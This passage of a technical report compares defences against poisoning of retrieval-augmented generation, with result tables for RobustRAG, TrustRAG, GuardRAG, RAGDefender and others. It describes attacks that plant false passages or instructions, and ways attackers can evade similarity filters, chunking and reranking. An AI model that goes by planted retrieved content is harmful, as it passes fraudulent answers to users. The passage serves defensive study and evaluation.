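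*RAGSentinel* compares ordinary RAG with six defences. Three of these, not yet described in this report, rely on the model's own judgement. InstructRAG has the model write out how the passages lead to its answer. AstuteRAG has it reconcile the passages with its parametric knowledge. TrustRAG groups similar passages, removes suspicious ones, and checks the rest against the model's parametric knowledge.

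One of the ten passages was poisoned. The attacks were PoisonedRAG's false statements, planted instructions, and Adversarial Decoding, which produces fluent false text. The researchers tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 100 questions from each of three datasets. That gives 27 results per system, and the table shows their averages in percent.

| System | Correct | Attacker's answer | Attacker's answer, HotpotQA only |
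|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 49 | 43 | 56 |
| InstructRAG | 60 | 33 | 42 |
| CrAM | 57 | 31 | 44 |
| RobustRAG | 67 | 16 | 28 |
| AstuteRAG | 69 | 15 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 73 | 14 | 17 |
| *RAGSentinel* | 66 | 6 | 8 |

*RAGSentinel* has by far the lowest attack success rate but only the fourth-highest accuracy. The same trade-off appears in individual results, such as those on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B under PoisonedRAG. RobustRAG answered 69% of these questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 11%, while *RAGSentinel* answered 63% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 4%. CrAM's rates were 48% and 39%, close to ordinary RAG's 53% and 40%.

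The two rankings differ because *RAGSentinel* gave neither the right answer nor the attacker's on more than a quarter of questions, compared with about an eighth for TrustRAG. Its filter discards at least half of the list, and this sometimes removes the evidence for the right answer. TrustRAG and AstuteRAG can fall back on information from the model's training. If the danger is a fraudulent phone number, *RAGSentinel*'s 6% matters more than its lower accuracy. For general questions, TrustRAG is the better choice on these figures.

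The team that ran this test developed one of the defences and configured all the others, which is a reason for caution, particularly about CrAM. CrAM scales attention by outside credibility scores, but the paper describes it as a filter that removes documents by checking them against each other. Its poor results may therefore reflect how the team set it up.

RobustRAG did worst on HotpotQA, where its attack success rate was 28%, compared with 12% on Natural Questions and 7% on MS-MARCO. A benign passage often can't answer a HotpotQA question by itself, but a poisoned passage can state a complete false answer. RobustRAG still answered 59% of these questions correctly under attack in *RAGSentinel*'s test, so Choudhary and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that isolated responses to HotpotQA questions are always "I don't know".

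### The attention filter against RobustRAG

Choudhary and colleagues compared their Attention-Variance Filter with RobustRAG in 30 settings, and again the ranking depends on the measure. RobustRAG's keyword aggregation had the lower attack success rate in 23 settings, with an average of 4.0% against 5.8% for the filter. But its accuracy under attack was also lower than the filter's in 17 settings.

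The filter's largest lead in accuracy over keyword aggregation was 77% to 57%, on multiple-choice RealtimeQA questions with Mistral-7B and planted instructions. This lead is doubtful. For multiple-choice questions, Xiang and colleagues replace keyword counting with a vote, which has a certified accuracy of 71% for the same model, dataset and number of passages. The measured 57% is below that guarantee, which suggests that Choudhary and colleagues used the keyword counting meant for free-text answers. The filter's 77% is a much smaller lead over the vote's guaranteed 71%, and the filter has no guarantee.

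Their keyword rule also differs from the later published version. It keeps words that appear in more answers than there are poisoned passages. With one poisoned passage, a word must therefore appear in at least two answers, whereas the later threshold sometimes requires only one. This may explain why RobustRAG was both safer and less accurate in the newer test. With false statements on RealtimeQA and Mistral-7B, its attack success rate was 6% instead of 15%, and its accuracy was 55% instead of 72%.

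A much simpler baseline did almost as well as the attention filter. The researchers used ColBERTv2, a model that scores how relevant a passage is to a question, and deleted the passage it ranked highest. Across three models, three datasets and three attacks, the attacks then succeeded 7.4% of the time on average, compared with 6.1% with the filter and 30% with a prompt that warned the model about misleading passages. The poisoned passages in these tests evidently stood out because they answered the question unusually directly. Deleting the most relevant passage is a poor policy for a search tool, but the baseline's success shows that these attacks are easy to catch.

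### Do the results hold for newer models?

Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested defences on newer ones as well, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. The researchers planted one document per question in the collection and retrieved five passages. The table shows the average attack success rate (%) over five attacks and three datasets. "Rewording" means paraphrasing the user's question before the search.

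| Model | No defence | Rewording | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74 | 68 | 70 | 58 | 55 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 70 | 60 | 58 | 30 | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 72 | 40 | 57 | 26 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69 | 65 | 21 | 53 | 58 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 70 | 20 | 57 | 8 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 46 | 42 | 17 | 33 | 43 | 9 |

Without a defence, GPT-5.2 gave the attacker's answer about as often as Mistral-7B. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests without defences, GPT-4o gave it 46% of the time on average and GPT-5.5 gave it 50% of the time. The most effective attack against GPT-5.5 succeeded on 69% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset. Stronger models are available at the end of 2026, but nothing in these results suggests that newer models resist a single poisoned passage without a defence.

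RobustRAG had the lowest average attack success rate on every model except GPT-5.2. Its results varied little between attacks, as isolation should ensure. On Natural Questions, the five attacks succeeded on 55% to 92% of questions when GPT-5.2 had no defence, and on 15% to 21% when it used RobustRAG. RobustRAG again did worst on HotpotQA, where the average success rate was 30%, compared with 15% on Natural Questions and 11% on MS-MARCO.

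The defences that rely on the model's judgement varied far more. InstructRAG barely helped Mistral-7B but cut GPT-5.2's rate from 73% to 20%. AstuteRAG cut GPT-5.2's rate to 8%, the best result in the table, but left GPT-5-mini at 58% and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-flash. GPT-5.2 probably knows the answers to many questions in these older public datasets, which would help it reject a false passage. Its rate with AstuteRAG may therefore be higher than 8% on recent news.

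The test has three limitations. Zhurekbay and colleagues report attack success but not accuracy. They count any response that contains the attacker's answer as a successful attack, even if the response rejects that answer. They also tested none of the attention methods, so the evidence for those methods still comes largely from older and smaller models.

### Why the same attack scores 9% or 68%

TrustRAG let through 14% of attacks in the *RAGSentinel* comparison but more than half on most models in the *DenialRAG* comparison. Differences in the attacks explain part of the gap, but it remains when the attack, model, dataset and retriever are nominally the same. With PoisonedRAG, Mistral-7B and Natural Questions, TrustRAG let through 18% of attacks in *RAGSentinel* and 63% in *DenialRAG*, and AstuteRAG let through 10% and 42%. RobustRAG's results differed much less, at 11% and 18%.

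Results for the undefended system vary just as widely across studies. The table shows how often Mistral-7B, without a defence, gave the attacker's answer on Natural Questions in six studies, each using one poisoned passage based on PoisonedRAG's method.

| Study | Passages retrieved | Attacker's answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues | 10 | 9 |
| Xiang and colleagues | 10 | 37 |
| *RAGSentinel* | 10 | 40 |
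| Tan and colleagues | 8 | 46 |
| Dekel and colleagues | 5 | 55 |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues | 5 | 68 |

The two highest rates come from the studies that retrieved only five passages, where there were fewer other passages to counter the poisoned one. The number of passages can't explain the differences among the three studies that retrieved ten.

On RealtimeQA the gap is even wider, with Xiang and colleagues reporting an attack success rate of 80% and Choudhary and colleagues reporting 23.4%. The position of the false passage explains little of this gap. Scoring doesn't explain it either, because both teams count an attack as successful when the attacker's answer appears in the response. Choudhary and colleagues use a stricter rule for correct answers, which would tend to lower their accuracy, but they still report higher accuracy under attack, 50% compared with 16%.

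The studies differ most clearly in how often they repeated the false text within the poisoned passage. Xiang and colleagues repeated it ten times, to simulate a strong attacker, while Choudhary and colleagues repeated it twice. In the second study, the average false passage on RealtimeQA had 391 characters and the average benign one 193, so one copy of the false text was about 195 characters long. If the texts in the two studies were of similar length, one poisoned passage among ten made up about 18% of the retrieved text with two copies and 53% with ten.

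Llama 2's results fit this explanation. Its attack success rate for false statements on RealtimeQA was 76% in the first study and 17% in the second, but for planted instructions the rates were 97% and 88%. Repetition may help a false claim more than an instruction, which may need to appear only once to work. Mistral-7B fits less well, since its rate for instructions also fell, from 66% to 27%. Prompts could account for some of the remaining difference, because Xiang and colleagues included worked examples in theirs, and models can react differently to such examples. A test that varied only the number of copies would show how much repetition matters.

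The choice of questions also affects the results. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that their system answered correctly without an attack, which should make the attacker's task harder. They report that PoisonedRAG succeeded on 33% of Natural Questions items against GPT-4o and 49% against GPT-4o-mini. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who also planted one text per question, report 52% and 69% for the same models.

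A reported drop in attack success, such as "from 80% to 15%", depends heavily on how the researchers set up the undefended test that produced the 80%. Comparing defences within one study is more informative, provided that each defence runs as its designers intended.

### A broader benchmark

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences under one protocol. It is more neutral than the comparisons above because it does not promote a defence of its own. However, it is not fully independent, since it includes attacks that some of the same researchers designed, and two of them later worked on *RAGSentinel*.

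In these tests, methods for detecting poisoned text had almost no effect on most attacks. Defences that change the prompt or the retrieval procedure helped against attacks meant to make the system refuse to answer, but did little against attacks that promote a chosen false answer. Hybrid defences, which combine detection with these changes, did best but stopped only some attacks.

These findings apply less to a single poisoned passage than they seem to. The benchmark reports an F1 score for retrieval, which is high only if the system retrieves most of the planted texts and little else. PoisonedRAG scored 0.96 on Natural Questions, so more than nine in ten retrieved passages must have been poisoned. Methods that look for agreement among passages could not be expected to work when so many of the passages were poisoned.

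The benchmark's most useful result for system designers is that PoisonedRAG succeeded much less often when the researchers expanded each dataset with additional texts supporting the correct answer. Its success rate fell from 62% to 11% on the medium-sized expansion of Natural Questions and from 81% to 20% on HotpotQA. The F1 score roughly halved in both cases, so the extra texts pushed some poisoned texts out of the results and also gave the model more correct evidence to weigh against those that remained. Retrieving more passages from the expanded collections brought in more poisoned texts but did not make the attacks more successful.

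Even with this protection, one attack that Zhang, Chen and colleagues designed to work with a single text succeeded on 50% of questions from the expanded Natural Questions set. The protection also requires many sources that state the correct answer.

The benchmark also covers more elaborate systems. Poisoned texts written for ordinary RAG worked against several of these, including agents that use retrieval. They worked less well in conversations with several turns and in systems that decide for each question whether to retrieve anything.

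### Chunking and reranking

In practice, many RAG systems divide each document into chunks, retrieve the chunks most similar to the question, and then have a slower model, the reranker, choose which ones go into the prompt. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks succeed against such systems. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate was 88.2% without chunking or reranking and 13.25% with both. Across three existing attacks, three datasets and six models, success rates fell from 84–96% to 12–37%.

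Nie and colleagues give two reasons. First, chunking can separate the part of a poisoned document that matches the question from the part that makes the false claim. Second, rerankers give higher scores to passages that answer the question directly and make sense on their own, which vector similarity does not guarantee. They measured the effect of chunking by comparing the best chunk's similarity to the question with the whole document's. With 128-character chunks, the median PoisonedRAG document kept only 32% of its original similarity.

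The success rates don't show what share of poisoned passages reached the prompt, because an attack can also fail after that point. The reason PoisonedRAG did so badly is also unclear. Choudhary and colleagues used false texts of about 195 characters, short enough to fit whole in a chunk of 256 or 512 characters. They also found that rerankers consistently gave poisoned passages high relevance scores, which is why deleting the top-ranked passage worked so well. Nie and colleagues may have used longer documents, or differences between the rerankers may explain part of the conflict between the two studies. Until someone resolves it, designers should not assume that reranking removes poisoned passages.

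An attacker who plans for chunking and reranking can overcome both. Nie and colleagues designed such an attack and tested defences against it on four models. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 89% to 96% of questions. InstructRAG, AstuteRAG, TrustRAG and a related method, SeCon-RAG, reduced this only to between 65% and 86%. The researchers did not test RobustRAG or any attention method against it.

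All the comparisons in this section use systems that researchers built from public datasets and models. The attacks on live search tools described earlier, such as the false hot-dog ranking, didn't test any of these defences, so they can't show which would work best in a commercial product.

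## What if several poisoned passages are retrieved?

Most of the results so far involve one poisoned passage among five or ten. An attacker who can publish one false page can often publish several, and false pages that agree with each other are harder to defend against, because many of these defences treat agreement as a sign of truth.

### When the passages cannot settle the question

Suppose a search for the highest mountain returns ten passages. Three name Everest, four are about mountains but don't answer the question, and three are poisoned and name Fuji. Seven of the ten are benign, but only three of those name Everest, so the evidence is tied.

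When three passages name Everest as the highest mountain and three poisoned ones name Fuji, no rule that uses only the passages can guarantee the right answer. The search could return the same ten texts in a world where Fuji really is the highest and an attacker planted the three Everest passages. The rule would give the same answer in both worlds, so it would be wrong in at least one. A guarantee is also impossible if poisoned passages outnumber useful ones, because an attacker with five could write three about Fuji and make the other two irrelevant, which recreates the tie. But if four passages named Everest and the attacker could plant at most three, the second world would be impossible because the attacker could not have planted all four.

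Xiang and colleagues define what RobustRAG can achieve only for cases where useful benign passages outnumber poisoned ones, because otherwise even a person could not answer reliably from the passages alone. They exclude the model's parametric knowledge because retrieval would be unnecessary if that knowledge were reliable.

It is not enough for most of the retrieved passages to be unpoisoned. If only about three in ten are useful, as in *ReliabilityRAG*'s search results, three poisoned passages can force a tie.

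### How defences degrade

RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero when five of the ten retrieved passages are poisoned. This is unavoidable because at most five useful passages remain, too few to outnumber the poisoned ones.

The filter in *RAGSentinel* also needs a majority of benign passages. With Mistral-7B and one or two poisoned passages in ten, the attack success rate stayed below 14% and accuracy above 56% on all three datasets. With four or more, attacks succeeded more often than the system answered correctly. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 63% with one poisoned passage to 31% with five. The researchers attribute the drop to the honest-majority assumption being nearly violated, but five in ten violates it outright. Four in ten satisfies it, and the results there may be poor because only some of the six benign passages are useful.

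In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave five systems the same lists of ten passages, three or five of which were poisoned. The table shows their results for Llama-2-13B as percentages, averaged over HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS-MARCO.

| Defence | Three poisoned: correct | Three poisoned: attacker's answer | Five poisoned: correct | Five poisoned: attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
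| None | 31 | 71 | 27 | 81 |
| InstructRAG | 51 | 38 | 15 | 80 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 28 | 34 | 70 |
| *ReliabilityRAG* | 80 | 15 | 61 | 40 |
| GuardRAG | 85 | 6 | 85 | 5 |

RobustRAG helps a great deal against three poisoned passages but little against five. With GPT-4o and five poisoned passages, it gave the attacker's answer on 33% of questions, compared with 31% without any defence. GuardRAG, the researchers' own method, was as accurate with five as with three, because it looks for similarity among the poisoned passages and does not need most of the retrieved passages to be benign.

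SDAG, which blocks attention between passages, also becomes less effective because the answer can still attend directly to every false passage. Dekel and colleagues found that when three of ten passages were poisoned on HotpotQA, SDAG reduced attack success only from 82% to 67%.

### Similarity as a warning sign

Passages written for the same attack tend to resemble each other. The attacker often has one language model write several versions of a false claim, and each version must match the question closely enough for the retriever to select it. In 896 of the 900 poisoned lists that Jiao and colleagues examined, the poisoned passages were closer, on average, to each other than to the benign ones. For PoisonedRAG texts on HotpotQA, the average distance was 0.35 between two poisoned passages and 0.65 between two benign ones.

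Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, use this pattern in a filter called RAGDefender. It first estimates how many passages are poisoned and then decides which ones to remove. For questions that a single passage can answer, it works as follows:

1. It divides the passages into two clusters of similar texts.
2. It picks five prominent words from the list and counts the passages that contain at least three of them. If more than half of the passages do, it takes the larger cluster's size as its estimate, N, of the number of poisoned passages. Otherwise it takes the smaller cluster's size.
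3. It finds the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, or the single most similar pair if N is 1.
4. It adds up the squared similarities of the pairs that each passage belongs to, and removes the N passages with the highest totals.

In the tied mountain example, suppose the three Fuji passages form the smaller cluster and the system correctly sets N = 3. The three most similar pairs are then probably the three pairs of Fuji passages. The system removes all three passages, leaving only Everest as an answer.

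Now suppose there is only one Fuji passage and the system correctly sets N = 1. It finds the most similar pair of passages, which is probably two Everest passages, and removes one of them. The Fuji passage stays in the list because it has no near-copy.

Dekel and colleagues observed this failure on HotpotQA. With one poisoned passage in five, attacks succeeded on 68% of questions without RAGDefender and 70% with it. With two in five, RAGDefender cut the rate from 77% to 32%, so planting a second false passage made the attack much less effective against this filter.

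Filtering sometimes removes a lone poisoned passage. When one of ten retrieved passages was poisoned, RAGDefender cut attack success on HotpotQA from 66% to 25%. This may be because of how it sets N for multi-hop questions. N is the number of passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both above the corresponding values for the whole list. Since no more than half of the passages can be above a median, N is at most 2 in a list of five and 5 in a list of ten. The filter then examines one pair in the short list but up to ten pairs in the long one, where it may also remove half of the passages. The wider search is more likely to catch a false passage written to match the question closely.

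### What similarity filters assume

These filters can work even when most of the passages are poisoned. One of Kim and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions used 20 poisoned passages for every five benign ones, and only one of the five contained the answer. With GPT-4o, RAGDefender answered 73% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 3%. RobustRAG answered 18% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 84%.

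RAGDefender relies on an assumption about how attackers write and offers no guarantee if they write differently, so it does not contradict the limit on what can be proved from the passages alone. For example, three Fuji passages as varied as the three Everest passages would restore the tie.

Kim and colleagues tested attacks meant to make the poisoned passages less alike by reducing their vector similarity, substituting synonyms or paraphrasing. With twice as many poisoned passages as benign ones on MS-MARCO, these attacks succeeded on 8% to 15% of questions. The filter did much worse in BlendedRAG, one of three more elaborate RAG systems the researchers tested with six poisoned passages for each benign one. Attacks there succeeded on 62% of questions from Natural Questions and 78% of those from MS-MARCO.

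GuardRAG removes a whole cluster at once. It retrieves ten passages instead of five, deletes near-duplicates, and sets a distance threshold for each question. To do this, it measures how far each passage is from its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and places the threshold in the middle of the largest gap between them. It then groups passages that are closer than the threshold and scores each cluster:

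suspicion = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) / (average spread + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The system deletes the highest-scoring cluster that has at least three members, and if there is no such cluster it keeps everything. One or two poisoned passages are therefore safe from deletion unless they fall into a cluster with others. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weaker when the search returns only a few poisoned passages.

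An attacker might exploit this by splitting the false passages into separate groups. Jiao and colleagues split five passages into groups of three and two, and attack success was only 6%, compared with 76% without the defence. But the filter deletes only one cluster, so it could have removed at most three of the five passages if the groups had been separate. It removed 99% of the poisoned passages, so the two groups must nearly always have merged, and the test does not show how GuardRAG handles an attacker who keeps them apart. In a stronger test, the attacker wrote 15 candidates and used feedback from the defence to choose five. Attack success rose to 23%, and accuracy was 64%.

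Benign passages can also resemble the poisoned ones. One question was which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania. Five poisoned passages named Montgomery County, and four benign ones correctly named Lehigh County. GuardRAG put all nine in one cluster and deleted it, leaving only a page of apartment listings. The model still answered correctly, presumably from parametric knowledge, so the case counted as a success even though the filter had removed all the evidence.

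### Combining a filter with an attention mask

One reason to use RAGDefender and SDAG together is that RAGDefender can miss a lone poisoned passage and SDAG is weak against several. RAGDefender filters out the passages that are most alike, and SDAG's attention mask limits the effect of any poisoned ones that remain. Dekel and colleagues tested the combination with Llama-8B, and the table gives attack success rates in percent on HotpotQA with ten passages.

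| Poisoned passages | No defence | SDAG | RAGDefender | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 28 | 25 | 14 |
| 2 | 77 | 50 | 28 | 19 |
| 3 | 82 | 67 | 38 | 26 |

Combining RAGDefender with SDAG gave the lowest attack success rate in every row, but it was no more accurate than RAGDefender alone. With three poisoned passages, RAGDefender and the combination each answered 21% of questions correctly, compared with 10% for SDAG and 7% for no defence. On Natural Questions, adding SDAG to RAGDefender lowered attack success from 20% to 14% but also lowered accuracy from 38% to 34%.

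Adding the filter to the mask can also let more attacks succeed. With one poisoned passage in five on HotpotQA, 41% of attacks succeeded against SDAG alone and 50% against the combination. The filter was probably removing benign passages, leaving fewer to counter the poisoned one.

A similarity filter could also run before aggregation. If it removed two of the three Fuji passages in the tied example, Everest would win the vote three to one. Xiang and colleagues similarly suggest that a defence at the retrieval step could reduce the number of poisoned passages before RobustRAG combines the answers.

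Such combinations work best when each defence can stop attacks that evade the other. The three layers of *TriShieldRAG* failed together, and an attacker might similarly get past both defences here by modelling each false passage on a different benign one. The false passages would then be less like each other, making them harder for RAGDefender to detect, and more like the benign ones, which weakens SDAG. Dekel and colleagues' comparison did not test this strategy.

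### Retrieving more passages

Retrieving more passages helps little by itself, although it should increase the share of benign ones if the attacker has planted a fixed number. With three poisoned passages on HotpotQA, Jiao and colleagues increased the list from five passages to ten without filtering. Attack success fell only from 76% to 74%, and accuracy rose from 22% to 26%.

The extra passages are much more useful once a filter has removed the poison. With GuardRAG's clustering, accuracy was 60% with five retrieved passages and 86% with ten. Removing three poisoned passages from a list of five leaves at most two to answer from, whereas a list of ten still has seven.

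Longer lists also helped *RAGSentinel* when only one passage was poisoned. As the list grew from eight to 18 passages, accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 60% to 71%, and the attack success rate on HotpotQA fell from 8% to 2%. For RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues found smaller gains beyond ten passages because lower-ranked results usually add little relevant information. For example, an irrelevant fifteenth passage enlarges the benign majority but adds no support for Everest.

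*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGuard, a defence that retrieves 15 passages instead of five and filters them. It is unrelated to the method of the same name that leaves out one passage at a time. The defence splits each passage into two halves and measures each half's perplexity, which is high when the wording is hard for a language model to predict. It removes a passage if the halves differ unusually in perplexity, if either half has unusually high perplexity, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question. The model then answers from the five highest-ranked passages that remain.

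With five poisoned texts per question in the collection, this system answered 97% to almost 100% of questions correctly on the three main datasets. These figures need caution because the same system scored 100% on Natural Questions without an attack, far above the accuracy in most other studies. The similarity test in the tested version must also have differed from its description, which sets the limit at the 97.5th percentile of similarity among randomly chosen texts. Nearly everything a search returns would exceed that limit, yet the reported error rates are low.

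Accuracy began to fall when there were more than seven poisoned texts per question, although the filter's error rates barely changed. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of clean evidence. Most questions had no more than five relevant clean texts in the whole collection, so once the system had retrieved those, retrieving more passages could not add clean evidence.

The paper also gives a lower bound on accuracy, but it is too weak to be useful. If x is the chance that a retrieved text is poisoned and survives the filters, the bound is

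accuracy ≥ 1 − e^(−ck), where c = x(1/2 − x)²/3

With k = 5, this is at most about 3% for any x. It also assumes that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of its passages are benign, which would count irrelevant passages as support.

### Using what the model already knows

Only evidence from outside the passages can break a tie between useful and poisoned ones. This evidence can come from search rank, which *ReliabilityRAG* uses to break ties, or from the model's parametric knowledge. For example, if the model learned in training that Everest is the highest mountain, that is a reason to reject Fuji, however many passages name it.

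AstuteRAG and TrustRAG both use parametric knowledge in this way. AstuteRAG can have the model write several passages from memory to compare with the retrieved ones. TrustRAG first applies a similarity filter, which splits the passages into two clusters and looks for a tightly packed group. It also checks whether the passages in a suspicious cluster share much of their wording, to avoid deleting benign passages along with a lone poisoned one. The model then writes one passage from memory, groups the consistent information, discards what conflicts or is irrelevant, and decides whether to base its answer on its own knowledge or the retrieved evidence.

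In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much each stage of their defence contributed against one poisoned passage, using the model Mistral-Nemo. On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 68% of questions without a defence, 54% with TrustRAG's filter alone and 13% with both stages. The attack succeeded on 24% with AstuteRAG. Most of TrustRAG's protection therefore came from the second stage, as its designers intended for single-passage attacks.

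The benefit of retrieval under attack depends on the dataset. Mistral-Nemo answered 57% of HotpotQA questions correctly without retrieval and 74% with TrustRAG under attack. On Natural Questions, the model did slightly better without retrieval (70%) than with TrustRAG under attack (67%).

Cheng and colleagues tested TrustRAG with five poisoned texts per question. On Natural Questions, it detected 94% of the poisoned texts but removed 55% of the benign ones, and it answered 56% of questions correctly. On HotpotQA, it detected 98% of the poisoned texts, removed 69% of the benign ones and answered 77% of questions correctly. What the model learned in training can make up for some of the lost evidence, but only on subjects it knows.

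The model's memory offers no such help with last week's news or a company's internal documents. *RAGSentinel* identifies the further danger that a false passage may match an error already in the model's memory. If a company changed its phone number after the model was trained, for example, a poisoned passage could repeat the old number. The model's memory would then support the old number, even against several truthful passages that give the new one.

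## What do these defences cost when nobody is attacking?

Attacks are probably rare in most systems, but a defence runs on every question, so it can lower overall accuracy if it spoils more correct answers than it saves from attacks. The widest comparison of accuracy without an attack comes from the tests in *RAGSentinel*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

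| System | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 73 | 73 | 82 | 76 |
| InstructRAG | 77 | 74 | 83 | 78 |
| AstuteRAG | 73 | 69 | 82 | 75 |
| TrustRAG | 75 | 69 | 79 | 74 |
| CrAM | 70 | 70 | 78 | 73 |
| *RAGSentinel* | 68 | 66 | 76 | 70 |
| RobustRAG | 65 | 56 | 81 | 67 |

With one poisoned passage, ordinary RAG's accuracy fell to 49% in these tests, while RobustRAG's stayed at 67%. RobustRAG therefore loses 9 points on a clean question and gains 18 on an attacked one. If p is the share of questions under attack, it raises overall accuracy only when

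18p > 9(1 − p), or p > 1/3

TrustRAG is worth using once about 6% of questions are under attack. This calculation treats all wrong answers as equally harmful, which is often unreasonable. If one fraudulent phone number does as much damage as 100 ordinary mistakes, RobustRAG is worth using once about one question in 300 is under attack.

The averages hide large differences between models. *RAGSentinel* describes its loss when there is no attack as negligible and notes that it matches ordinary RAG on MS-MARCO with Mistral-7B, at 82%. With Llama-3.1-8B on the same dataset, it scored 72%, compared with 86% for ordinary RAG.

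The effect on accuracy also depends on the defence's settings. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, Xiang and colleagues report 71% accuracy for keyword aggregation and 69% for ordinary RAG, so the defence did not lower accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues, who used a stricter keyword threshold, report 56% for keyword aggregation and 72% for ordinary RAG. Across their five models and two sets of open-ended questions, keyword aggregation lowered accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points and their own attention filter lowered it by 4.

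### Questions that need two passages

For the earlier question "Who first climbed the highest mountain?", passage A names Everest as the highest mountain but doesn't mention climbers. Passage B describes Hillary and Tenzing's ascent of Everest but doesn't say that Everest is the highest. RobustRAG prompts the model to use the passage and not its prior knowledge, so the correct response to either passage alone is "I don't know". If all the useful passages resemble A or B, the system has no answers to combine, even though the list contains both facts.

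In practice the model may ignore the instruction and name the highest mountain from its training. It could not answer a question about a company's internal documents this way. Keyword aggregation can also succeed if the model writes down partial facts instead of abstaining, because the final list may then contain both "Everest" and "Hillary", whereas a vote does not combine partial facts.

Larger groups help only if A and B fall in the same group, and RobustRAG groups passages that are adjacent in the ranking. If A and B are at random positions among ten passages, they have a 20% chance (9 in 45) of sharing a group of three. Groups of five raise the chance to 44%, but then there are only two groups, and one poisoned passage can force a tie.

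As expected, RobustRAG was less accurate than ordinary RAG on HotpotQA. With Mistral-7B, it answered 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for ordinary RAG. The gap was 21 points with Llama-3.1-8B and 16 with Qwen-2.5-7B, roughly twice the gap on Natural Questions.

It still answered more than half of the questions, partly because some HotpotQA questions don't really need two passages. For example, the earlier question about which station broadcast a television episode needs only one retrieved passage, which gives the station as NBC.

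The size of the loss is uncertain, because RobustRAG did better under attack in some of these tests. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, its accuracy was 55% without an attack and 64% to 68% with one. Some false passages may have helped by mentioning the correct answer. One of the published poisoned texts gives a false minimum age of 45 for withdrawals from a US retirement account, but also mentions the real one, 59½.

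Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each. To find who first climbed the highest mountain, for example, the system would look up the highest mountain and then search for who first climbed Everest. They have not tested this proposal, because their experiments used only questions that one passage can answer. Its main weakness is that errors accumulate. If each step were as hard as a Natural Questions item, which RobustRAG answers correctly 64% of the time with Mistral-7B, and errors were independent, both steps would succeed only 41% of the time. Real sub-questions may well be easier. The second search also adds delay and gives an attacker another list of passages to poison.

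Filters can also prevent the model from combining facts across passages. *ReliabilityRAG* puts whole passages into its final prompt, but it first discards every passage that isn't enough on its own for the model to answer the question. If the answer depends on two passages together, the filter could discard both. The paper's tests don't measure this loss, because they used three sets of short questions and a set of biographies, none designed to require several passages.

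The filter in *RAGSentinel* keeps at most five passages out of ten. If a question needs two of the ten, a random choice of five would include both only 22% of the time. Filtering lowered the HotpotQA score by only 7 points on average, so the filter must choose much better than chance, or many of the questions must need only one passage. SDAG keeps all the passages in one prompt and lets the question's tokens combine information from them, though it needed fine-tuning to avoid losing accuracy when there was no attack.

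### Correct claims with little support

Methods that rely on agreement between passages can discard a correction that few passages contain. In 2020, China and Nepal announced a new height for Everest of 8,848.86 metres, replacing 8,848. Suppose six retrieved passages give the old height, one gives the new one and three give neither. With seven answers, RobustRAG's keyword threshold is 1.4, so the new figure, with a count of one, is filtered out. A vote would also return the old height. If the NLI model in *ReliabilityRAG* treats the two figures as contradictory, the largest consistent set is the six outdated passages.

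The attention filter might also remove the passage with the new height, as it might any correct passage that stands alone.

A correction looks the same as an attack if the defence uses only the passages, since in both cases one source contradicts several that agree. Publication dates could separate the two, but attackers can fake them. *ReliabilityRAG* uses search rank only to break ties, so it would favour two older pages that agree over a single correction, even if the correction ranked first.

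Some questions have several correct answers. For example, "When was Michael Jordan born?" has more than one because two people share that name. Wang and colleagues built the RAMDocs dataset to test such cases. It has 500 questions, each with one to three valid answers, and each answer is supported by one to three documents. For each question, they also added up to two documents with the correct answer replaced by a wrong one, and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents.

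On average, a question comes with 5.5 documents, 3.8 of which support one of its 2.2 valid answers. Each valid answer therefore averages fewer than two supporting documents, so a false document often has as much support as a true one. RobustRAG's keyword rule would treat these questions inconsistently. It lets every keyword through when there are five or fewer answers, but with six it would delete any valid answer that appears in only one document.

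Every baseline that Wang and colleagues tested did worse as support for the different answers became more uneven. On AmbigDocs, an earlier dataset on which a system must give all valid answers, AstuteRAG with Llama-3.3-70B scored 11.4 points below their own method, MADAM-RAG, in which separate agents discuss the documents. AstuteRAG groups consistent information and filters out what conflicts, so it risks removing valid answers when the conflict is legitimate.

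Ordinary RAG also loses minority answers. With GPT-4o-mini, putting all the AmbigDocs documents in one prompt scored 11.5 points below MADAM-RAG. Some of the loss therefore comes from how models handle long, mixed prompts rather than from the defence.

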